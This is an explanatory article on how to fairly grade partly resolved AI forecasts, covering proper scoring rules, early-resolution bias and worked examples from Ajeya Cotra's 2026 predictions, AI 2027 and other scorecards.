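# Can hedged short-term AI predictions be judged fairly while most are still open?

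## What a hedged AI forecast is and how it is scored

A hedged forecast is a claim about the future that gives a probability or a range instead of a flat yes or no. People who follow artificial intelligence publish lists of such claims, such as Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026. These lists usually have a short horizon, meaning that the claims fall due within about two years. Each claim has a deadline and counts as true only if it comes true by that date.

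Suppose an author makes thirty claims, giving ten of them an 80% chance of coming true, ten a 20% chance and ten a 5% chance. Nine months later, four have come true, the other 26 are still undecided, and readers want to know how good the author is at forecasting. Statisticians have had good tools for judging this since the 1950s, but those tools require known outcomes. How soon a claim is decided depends on the kind of event it describes.

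### Scheduled and unscheduled events

Some events, such as elections, exam results and quarterly growth figures, have a date known in advance. Others can happen on any day before a deadline, or not at all. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, puts technological milestones in this unscheduled group, along with natural disasters and deaths.

When an event has no scheduled date, a forecast about it can resolve yes earlier than it can resolve no. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" in its *Scores FAQ*. The answer can become yes on any day before 2030, but it can be no only once 2030 begins. A claim that some AI model will pass a certain test before January works the same way. The opposite claim, that no model will pass, can fail on any day but succeed only at the deadline. This difference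 in timing causes early-resolution bias, the distortion in a partly resolved record whose hits arrive before its misses.

Small differences in wording decide whether a claim concerns a scheduled or an unscheduled event. The forecasting site GJ Open generally closes a question about something happening "before" or "by" a date as soon as it happens, but keeps a question about the situation "as of" a date open until that date, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. So "the top score on this benchmark as of 31 December" is scheduled, while "some model will score above 90% by 31 December" is unscheduled, though both concern the same leaderboard.

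Most AI claims appear to be unscheduled, but the evidence is indirect. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They found 775 scheduled events, 798 unscheduled ones that could only come true early, 197 that could only fail early, and 235 ambiguous ones, which they set aside. The label "AI" covered 2.0% of the 94,707 predictions on scheduled events and 3.0% of the 120,874 on unscheduled ones, or roughly 1,900 against 3,600. About two thirds of the AI predictions therefore concerned unscheduled events. The share was about four fifths for "Technology" but only about one quarter for "Computing & Math". These figures count predictions rather than questions, and different people write Metaculus questions and lists of AI predictions, so the figures give only a rough idea of the proportion in any one list.

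### Resolved, open and annulled claims

A claim is resolved when someone has settled its outcome as yes or no. Until then it is open, even if everyone feels sure of the outcome.

Some claims never resolve to yes or no. Metaculus marks a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them, for instance because an assumption behind it failed. It scores neither kind. The distinction matters little for judging a record, so "annulled" can stand for both. Conditional claims are especially likely to be annulled. If someone predicts that a model will top a leaderboard provided its maker releases it this year, and the maker doesn't, the prediction is annulled. In one case close to AI, Metaculus annulled *How many people will step down of OpenAI’s Executives or Board*, which asked about departures before a meeting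 on 10 October and had drawn forecasts from 21 people.

An annulled claim should be removed from the record and count neither for nor against the author. If one of the thirty claims is annulled, the author is scored on the remaining 29.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the claims. Lower scores are better. A claim given an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

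There are two versions of the Brier score. GJ Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 instead of the 0.09 given by the formula above. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, confirms that GJ Open's version is always twice the other for yes-or-no questions. Brier scores from different places are directly comparable only if they use the same version. The figures below use the smaller version unless the text says otherwise.

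The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better. An 80% claim that comes true scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one that fails scores ln 0.2 = −1.61.

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Log if it happens | Log if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
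| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |

The two scores treat confident errors differently. Metaculus compares a forecaster who says 99% with one who says 99.9%. On the log score, the bolder forecaster gains an extra 0.009 if the event happens and loses an extra 2.3 if it doesn't. On the Brier score, the same mistake adds less than 0.02 to the penalty, because no single claim can score worse than 1. The log score has no such limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

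### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Both scores are proper scoring rules: forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Say a forecaster believes that a claim has probability p and publishes the number q. With probability p the claim comes true and scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it fails and scores q². The expected score is therefore

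p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The published number q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 for publishing 80%, 0.17 for 90%, 0.20 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%. Forecasters therefore worsen their expected score if they exaggerate their confidence or hedge more than their beliefs warrant.

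Many natural-looking rules lack this property. One scores a forecast by its distance from the outcome, without squaring it. Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), include an exercise to show that a forecaster does best under this rule by saying 100% whenever the true probability is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. For someone who believes a claim is 80% likely, reporting 80% gives an expected distance of 0.32, while reporting 100% gives a better score of 0.20. Marking claims right or wrong by which side of 50% the forecast fell on, as a reader might when checking off a list of AI predictions, has a similar defect. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept that measure only as a sanity check, because it gives forecasters no reason to report honest probabilities.

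Properness also requires that the grader count failures as well as successes. If the grader scored only the claims that had already come true, an author would get the best score by putting 100% on every claim.

The same formula gives the score that a good forecaster should expect. When q equals p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which even an honest forecaster cannot reduce. If someone whose probabilities are right makes a hundred claims at 80%, eighty should come true and score 0.04 each, and twenty should fail and score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Claims at 20% also average 0.16, and claims at 5% average 0.0475. For the list of thirty, the expected score is about 0.12, with ten or eleven of the claims coming true. A forecaster who makes ten claims at 20% should expect about two to come true, even though each of those will score 0.64 and look embarrassing.

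### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. In the long run, about 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen. Real crowds can come close to this. In Hoga and Lehmann's data on 202 Metaculus forecasters, 23.2% of the scheduled events forecast at 25% happened, but only 17.1% of the unscheduled events with the same forecast did. Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to forecasters leaning towards outcomes that would earn them a score sooner.

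Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to what happens than to what doesn't. It is possible to have perfect calibration and no discrimination whatever. Imagine a hundred AI claims, of which twenty will come true, and two forecasters:

- Anna knows the overall rate and nothing else. She says 20% every time, and exactly 20% of her claims come true.
- Ben says 80% for twenty of the claims and 5% for the other eighty. Of the twenty, sixteen come true; of the eighty, four do.

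Both are perfectly calibrated. Anna's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.07, and only Ben has told anyone which developments to prepare for.

A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy explains the difference between Anna's and Ben's scores. The Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). Uncertainty is the score of a judge who, like Anna, always states the overall rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Miscalibration is zero for both forecasters. Discrimination measures how far the success rate in each group of forecasts lies from the overall rate. It is zero for Anna. For Ben it is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.09, so his score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

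On a short list of forecasts, the better forecaster can look less calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming Pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everybody else. The second forecaster looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% ones did, but this forecast was plainly more useful. The Brier score correctly rates the second forecaster better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099. Calling someone's AI predictions "well calibrated" is therefore weak praise unless we know how far the probabilities moved from the base rate.

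### When two scores can fairly be compared

Because p(1 − p) depends on p, a Brier score depends as much on the questions as on the forecaster. An author who fills a list with 5% claims about drastic events, and has the odds right, will score around 0.05, while an author with equally good judgment who forecasts truly contested questions at 50% each will score 0.25. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, also warns that average scores can differ simply because other people forecast easier questions. This matters a good deal for lists of AI predictions, because their authors choose their own claims.

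Mixing easy and hard questions in one average doesn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues give an example with fifty questions that have a base rate of 50% and fifty that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin-flip questions averages 0.125. Another forecaster, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.1. A reader who cares mainly about rare and drastic AI developments could easily pick the wrong expert from that average.

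The usual remedy is to compare people on the same questions. GJ Open takes a forecaster's average daily Brier score on a question and subtracts the crowd's median over the same days. Metaculus computes a similar "Peer score" from the log score. The dates should match too, so an author who published in January should be compared with the crowd's January forecasts, because its September forecasts can draw on months of later news.

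Even when forecasters answer the same questions, a handful of outcomes can produce a misleading ranking. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) lists several sets of probabilities for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. The paper's figures give Brier scores of about 0.30 for both the statistics site FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas betting odds, and 0.27 for an imaginary Washington Nationals fan who gave his team at least a 60% chance in every game. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than all three. Over 25,165 games between 2010 and 2019, however, Choe and Ramdas could show that the Las Vegas odds had been better on average than FiveThirtyEight for most of the period.

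An AI list with four hits and 26 open claims is closer to the seven games than to the 25,165, and people disagree about how to judge it. Some would grade it now, based on the claims that have resolved and how the rest are going. Others would wait until each claim's deadline has passed before judging that claim. Still others would score the open claims today against a substitute for the outcome, such as a market price or a later forecast by a good crowd.

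## The case for grading a record before the deadlines pass

People who grade AI forecasts early usually want to know whether AI is moving faster or slower than the forecaster expected while they can still act on the answer. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI systems take over coding at a leading AI company and then, during 2027, help to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically everything. Anyone who waited for the scenario's last date to pass would judge it in January 2028, too late to prepare for the events it describes.

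Waiting does less harm when claims fall due in December, but companies still set budgets and legislatures still vote on bills in the meantime. The people making those decisions will judge how the forecasts are going whether or not anyone publishes a careful interim assessment, and without one their judgment is likely to be careless.

Some forecasts offer little to grade before their deadlines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at around 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls the lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate. Intermediate predictions are valuable mainly to people who are willing to grade a forecast before its deadline.

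Early grading also helps forecasters correct themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, registered her predictions for 2025 in a survey on 13 December 2024. She came third of 421 forecasters, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. She later found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% roughly a week after she registered her forecast. She could learn from that jump immediately, with more than eleven months to go.

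An early grade is still not a Brier score, which requires outcomes. Early graders mostly use the forecast to measure how fast AI is progressing, and only secondarily to judge the forecaster.

### Cotra's list after seven weeks

Cotra published her list for 2026 in mid-January, with a deadline of 31 December. It begins with medians, meaning values that she thought the truth was equally likely to exceed or fall short of:

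- 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here half the time.
- 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.
- $110 billion for the combined annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
- 2% of respondents naming computers or technology as the most important issue in Gallup's monthly poll.
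- A four-point lead for optimism about AI over pessimism.

The next ten items are tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five categories. She gave the easier tasks about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to manage four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The last four items are extreme milestones, ranging from nearly full automation of AI research and development, which she gave a 10% chance, to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI, which she gave 0.5%.

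By early March, one of Cotra's median forecasts already looked too low. She had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. When she wrote the list, the longest was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so her forecast required about 2.3 doublings. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so about 1.3 of those doublings had apparently happened already. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

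The 12-hour figure alone is weak support for so large a revision. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, well beyond the 40 hours Cotra had given as her 80th percentile. She also had other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, although these had unusually precise specifications. She reasonably concluded that 24 hours was too low, but there was little evidence for any particular replacement.

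This forecast also shows that waiting does not always bring a better measurement. Cotra doubted that METR could produce tasks hard enough to measure the best models through December. By the middle of the year, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, as the usability expert Jakob Nielsen noted in *2026 AI and UX Predictions* (2026). If METR has no reliable figure at the deadline, the readings from earlier in the year may be the best available.

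### Ten verdicts in August

Cotra returned to the ten tasks on 13 August, which she described as "five months early". She worked with two AI models, Fable and Sol, and gave their opinions along with her own in Planned Obsolescence (2026). She calls a task "falsified" if AI can now do it. That word is confusing for the easier tasks, which she had predicted AI probably would do, so the table uses "done" instead.

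| Category | Easier task (about 80%) | Verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate in *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not done, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
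| Game design | Make a decent two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as named favourites or better | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Grading the Olympiad prediction took almost no judgment. The competition took place in July, and several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. Nothing that happens before December can change that result, so a grader can safely record it in August.

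The evidence from Pokémon was nearly as clear. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thought Fable's time was not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. She added that a child's brain does far more computation than the model, so the model arguably learned the game more efficiently.

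The birthday party and the visual novel were harder to judge. AI seemed able to do every component of planning a party, but nobody had documented a complete case. Fable rated it likely that someone had already done it, and Sol rated it unlikely. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer and settled on "unclear". For the visual novel, both models cited games on the online store Steam whose makers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that most of those games had taken more human work than one paragraph of instructions, but believed that AI could meet her strict criteria with good general-purpose software around it. She therefore gave the visual novel credit for what AI could probably do, but left the party at "unclear" because there was no known example. Her January list allowed for such verdicts, since she had said she would rely on the judgment of well-informed friends where a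 direct test was difficult.

The best short videos the models could find showed simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Cotra still expected AI to produce a short video that met her threshold by the end of the year. She wouldn't have been very surprised to see the longer film too, and later decided that she had set the two thresholds too close together.

Most of the remaining harder tasks were still well beyond AI. In one project, agents playing *Slay the Spire* won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. They apparently had help from software built for that game, which Cotra's terms exclude. Her August version of the task also compares the AI with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, which the January version doesn't mention. She was confident that no AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because she would have heard about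 the first one. She and both models agreed that the task involving the more ambitious game was clearly still beyond AI.

The mathematics paper had prompted the exercise. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra at first thought this settled the matter, but when she posted about it on X, several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She eventually called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when she made it. She conceded in a footnote that the prediction as worded might not come true even by the end of the year, because AI agents still write so poorly.

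### "Somewhat faster", and what Cotra did with it

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, game play and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that speed, progress she expected to take twelve months would take eight or nine.

This estimate is less certain than it looks. Cotra's list gave each task a probability of being done by the end of the year, but no expected completion date. Her percentage therefore compares the August verdicts with a schedule she never wrote down, and whether her published odds support that percentage depends on how many tasks they implied would be done by mid-August. Several verdicts are also debatable. AI had done two of the ten tasks on a strict reading and four on a generous one, which counts the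 visual novel and the mathematics paper.

She wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for the extreme milestones because easier ones had come somewhat early. One reason was that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. The other was that people whose views she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish. If they were right, the faster progress might only have brought the evidence into line with her existing forecasts.

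She had reasoned similarly in March. Some colleagues had found her 10% estimate for fully automated AI research a bit high, but after the news about Opus 4.6 she kept the number and wrote that it felt "in the right ballpark again".

A forecaster who leaves a probability unchanged is still making a judgment about the months that remain. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving between mid-January and the end of December, and is equally likely to arrive in any month. If it hasn't arrived by mid-August and nothing else has changed, its chance of arriving by the deadline has fallen to about 4%. A forecaster who still says 10% then must think either that the later months were always more likely or that the news has been encouraging enough to offset the lost time. Both are plausible for AI milestones, since capabilities build up during the year.

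Cotra's method for the ten tasks assumes little about the rest of the year. She recorded what AI could do in August and guessed that it would manage one more task by December. The 30% to 50% figure describes the past seven months, and she did not project it forwards.

### A speed for *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project did project its figure forwards. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a method with four steps: write a detailed scenario, wait a while, check whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, then speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario to match. The method measures speed with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means events are moving at the scenario's speed, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if a quantity took eight months to reach a level that the scenario had it reaching in six, the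 multiplier would be 6/8, or 0.75.

They graded 15 quantitative predictions for 2025, with results that varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
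- OpenAI's valuation stood at $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario had companies reaching in June.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although no company seemed to have carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main estimate is that progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 multipliers gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The estimates differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so a plain average gives that one subject almost half the weight. For example, if those seven averaged 90%, the other eight would need to average only about 62% for the overall mean to be 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore took a mean or median within each category before combining the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%.

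Lifland and Kokotajlo have a good reason for preferring the lower figure, 65%. They think most of the uncertainty about AI's future lies in what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and they can track those capabilities directly. Still, the choice of figure matters a great deal when it is used to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario's takeoff, its passage from automated coding to superintelligence, lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which produces their range of late 2027 to mid-2029. With the median of 84%, the takeoff would begin around May 2027 instead.

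The calculation assumes that the ratio between reality and the scenario will stay constant for years, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not fully believe. They expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, and after allowing for this they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A single prediction can also have two multipliers. METR's 80% time horizon for coding had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model. But the graph the forecasters originally shared contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on that graph. Progress was therefore either slightly faster than predicted or about a third slower, depending on whether the prediction is taken from the model or the graph.

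A wrong starting point also distorts the multiplier. *AI 2027* included estimates of how much AI was speeding up research on AI software. After publication, a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, and the forecasters decided their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. By late 2025 the speed-up had reached roughly that original estimate. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said that there had definitely been significant progress over the year, and that the forecast had arguably been graded too harshly. The forecast was wrong, but more about the level of the speed-up than its rate of growth, and the two are hard to separate with a multiplier.

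### The revised multiplier

The February grading used a cut-off of the end of 2025, so it left out Opus 4.6. Two months later the forecasters shortened their timelines for reasons other than a new grading, including an updated version of METR's tests and data from newly evaluated models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

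The multiplier rose in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which predictions they included and how they averaged them. At the start of October, the group's list of posts showed no later grading.

The rise from 65% to 70–90% may partly reflect faster progress, but nobody can say how much, because the forecasters did not grade the same set of predictions on both dates. Removing the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the slow SWE-bench result, would tend to raise the average, while removing the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace, would tend to lower it. The forecasters also began grading the speed-up of AI research separately for public and internal models. Their largest miss was on public attention to AI. The survey they had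 chosen showed no increase, but they thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

The new range implied earlier dates than the old headline. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Counting from April 2025, these dates fit a milestone about 20 months into the scenario, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33. A disagreement of 15 percentage points about the pace moves the date by about half a year.

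Kokotajlo gave the multiplier a small role in his own forecast. He relied mainly on a model with three other ways of predicting the milestone, and moved his date one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. He was also impressed that the four methods gave similar dates. From August, the group's forecasts described what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so they left out the possibility that governments might slow it down, which is a large assumption about the remaining time.

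### Credit for elapsed time

Nielsen's mid-year grading uses the simplest rule to account for the months that remain. In January he published 18 predictions about AI and user experience, and at the end of June he gave each a percentage for how much of it had come true. Half the year had passed, so he treated 50% as perfectly on track. His average was 63%, which he took as a sign that his predictions had not been aggressive enough.

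The rule depends on predictions coming true at an even rate through the year, and many don't. Nielsen gave his highest mark, 88%, to the prediction that the shortage of computing power would continue. A prediction about a shortage that already existed in January could get most of that mark without anything happening ahead of schedule. Marks also can't keep rising at the same rate, since a prediction at 88% in June would reach 176% in December.

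Nielsen's prediction that there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026 fits the rule worst. He called it "fully true so far" and gave it 48%, which was 50% because half the year had passed, minus two points because some experts claim AGI has already arrived. But a prediction of this kind can't come true before the year ends. Someone who gave it a 96% chance in January and thought the risk was equal in every month should have raised that to about 98% after six months without AGI. Readers who mistook the 48% for a probability would think the prediction was about as likely to fail as to come true, whereas Nielsen thought it had a large safety margin.

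Verbal grades can hide the same difficulty. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions from the previous year. One was that opposition to data centres would spread rapidly across the United States and sway some of the November 2026 elections. The report graded this one "Partial" because data centres had become a campaign issue and their critics had won primaries, but the effect on the November results was still unresolved. A reader who adds up the grades will count this as half a success, even though the prediction about the elections could still turn out to be right or wrong.

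A scorecard from June 2026 graded eight claims from *Situational Awareness*, the essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Three claims were "on track", including the enormous growth in spending on data centres. One was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. AGI by 2027 was among the open ones, with 18 months left. A grade of "on track" depends on the assumption that present trends will hold, while "open" and "too early" require no assumption about the time remaining and give the forecaster no credit.

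The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Aschenbrenner had expected openly available models to fade, and the grader marked this wrong because such models were only about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The verdict would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models. Because this condition is published, readers can later check the grader's verdict as well as Aschenbrenner's prediction.

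## The case for waiting until each deadline has passed

People who would rather wait accept that early evidence about AI is useful, but they object that the claims settled before their deadlines are an unfair sample of the list. Because of early-resolution bias, a grader who looks at those claims in August will see hits and hardly any misses, however good or bad the forecaster is.

### A perfect forecaster who looks wrong

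Suppose a forecaster makes a hundred claims at 30%, and 30% is the right probability for each. Fifty are due in June and fifty in December. By July the June claims have all resolved, with about 15 true and 35 false, as expected. About seven of the December claims have also come true, and the other 43 are open. A grader who counts everything settled so far has 57 claims, of which 22, or 39%, came true. The forecaster seems too cautious only because the count includes the December claims that came true early but leaves out those that will prove false, which stay open until the deadline.

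Lehmann showed the same effect on a larger scale by simulating 100,000 independent events, each with a bell-shaped spread of possible dates and a random deadline. His imaginary forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline, but not whether it would. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration after each tenth of the simulated period. Events had happened more often than the forecasts implied at every check except the last, when every deadline had passed and the forecasts matched the frequencies.

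He found the bias in real forecasts too. By August 2024, Metaculus had 2,018 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, on which 12,795 people had made 435,259 forecasts. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines that had not yet passed. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

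The shift could only be upwards, since all 35 early outcomes were "yes", but it is large for questions that made up only 1.7% of the total. A rough calculation makes its size less surprising. If 30% of the other questions resolved "yes" and every question drew equally many forecasts, the 35 early ones would raise the overall "yes" share by about 1.2 percentage points. On Cotra's list of ten tasks, all the settled claims in August were early hits.

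Early-resolution bias can also hide a real fault. Metaculus forecasters, for example, tend to overstate the chances of unscheduled events. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that when such events had a 70% chance of happening, the average forecast was 79%. They used only questions whose outcomes must have been known by the time the data were collected, so early hits did not distort these figures. Adding early hits would have made the overstated forecasts look more accurate than they were.

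### Counting a claim only after its deadline

Lehmann's remedy is to count a claim only once its deadline has passed, even if everyone has known the outcome for months. That way, the outcome doesn't affect when a claim enters the record. He notes that Metaculus makes this adjustment in its public track record.

The rule is less wasteful than it may seem, because people can still use early results as evidence of what AI can do. The result of the July Mathematical Olympiad, for example, is already final and can be used this way now. The rule only delays counting it towards a success rate or an average score, because claims that will fail can't be marked as failures until their deadlines pass.

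Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar rule for testing AI forecasters on past questions, which is to keep only questions that could be checked by now whatever the answer. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, since otherwise the traveller couldn't yet grade the prediction. They found that at least 3.8% of one published set of test questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another were trivial for the same reason.

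Forecasts of the best score so far have a similar asymmetry. Two of Cotra's medians in Planned Obsolescence, for METR's longest time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, are for records, which can't fall unless someone corrects a measurement. A time horizon of 30 hours in June would already show that the outcome would be above her median of 24, but a record of 12 hours would leave the question open, because a better model might appear in November. Her revenue forecast is for revenue in December, so no figure from June can settle it in either direction.

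Her forecasts for 2025 show how an early review can mislead. In January 2025, a reviewer could have reported the jump in FrontierMath scores but not the shortfalls on other benchmarks, which nobody could confirm until the end of the year.

### Cotra's ten tasks, rescored

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's August verdicts on her forecasts. On a generous reading, AI had done three of the five tasks she put at 80% and one of the five she put at 20%. Her forecasts for those four tasks averaged (3 × 0.8 + 0.2)/4, or 65%, and all four came true. Their Brier score is (3 × 0.04 + 0.64)/4 = 0.19.

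Suppose one more of the 80% claims comes true by the end of December and the rest fail. Four of the five 80% claims and one of the five 20% claims will have come true. She would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, although in August she looked far too cautious.

| How the grader counts | Claims counted | Share true | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, settled claims only, generous reading | 4 | 100% | 65% | 0.19 |
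| August, settled claims only, strict reading | 2 | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |
| August, generous reading, open claims treated as failures | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.22 |
| After the deadline, if one more 80% claim comes true | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |

Under the strict reading, only the Pokémon and Olympiad tasks count as done. Cotra then scores far better than she could expect to over the whole list, because she thought both settled claims were likely. Counting the open claims as failures makes her look too optimistic instead of too cautious, because those claims could still come true in the months they have left.

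Early scoring would also rank people badly. A rival who gave all ten tasks a 95% chance would have a Brier score of 0.0025 on the four done by August, much better than Cotra's 0.19. But if the year ended as in the last row of the table, the rival would score 0.45 on the full list, against her 0.16. Comparing people on the same questions is usually good practice, but it doesn't help here because early hits favour whoever gave the higher probabilities.

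### What early grading rewards

Forecasters may change their forecasts if they know people will grade them early. Hoga and Lehmann illustrate this with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the match in the second or third game, but she can lose it only in the third. A forecaster who prefers to get credit sooner therefore has a reason to overstate Alice's chances.

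Under the Brier score, the best number for a forecaster to publish is (p + er)/(1 + er), where p is the probability the forecaster actually believes, e is the chance that the event happens early, and r is the extra weight the forecaster puts on early credit. Suppose an AI milestone has a 50% chance of arriving this year, including a 30% chance of arriving by June. If early credit counts 20% more than late credit, the best number is 53%. If it counts twice as much as late credit, the best number is 62%. As the extra weight grows without limit, the best number approaches 100%. Forecasters are close to that extreme when readers share a list widely in summer and nobody looks at it again in January.

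The evidence that people respond to this incentive is fairly good. The gap between scheduled and unscheduled events remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared predictions by the same forecaster and balanced the topics. A general tendency to expect dramatic events could also produce this gap, but it would not explain why forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that could only fail early. The study is observational, and Hoga and Lehmann would like to see a controlled experiment.

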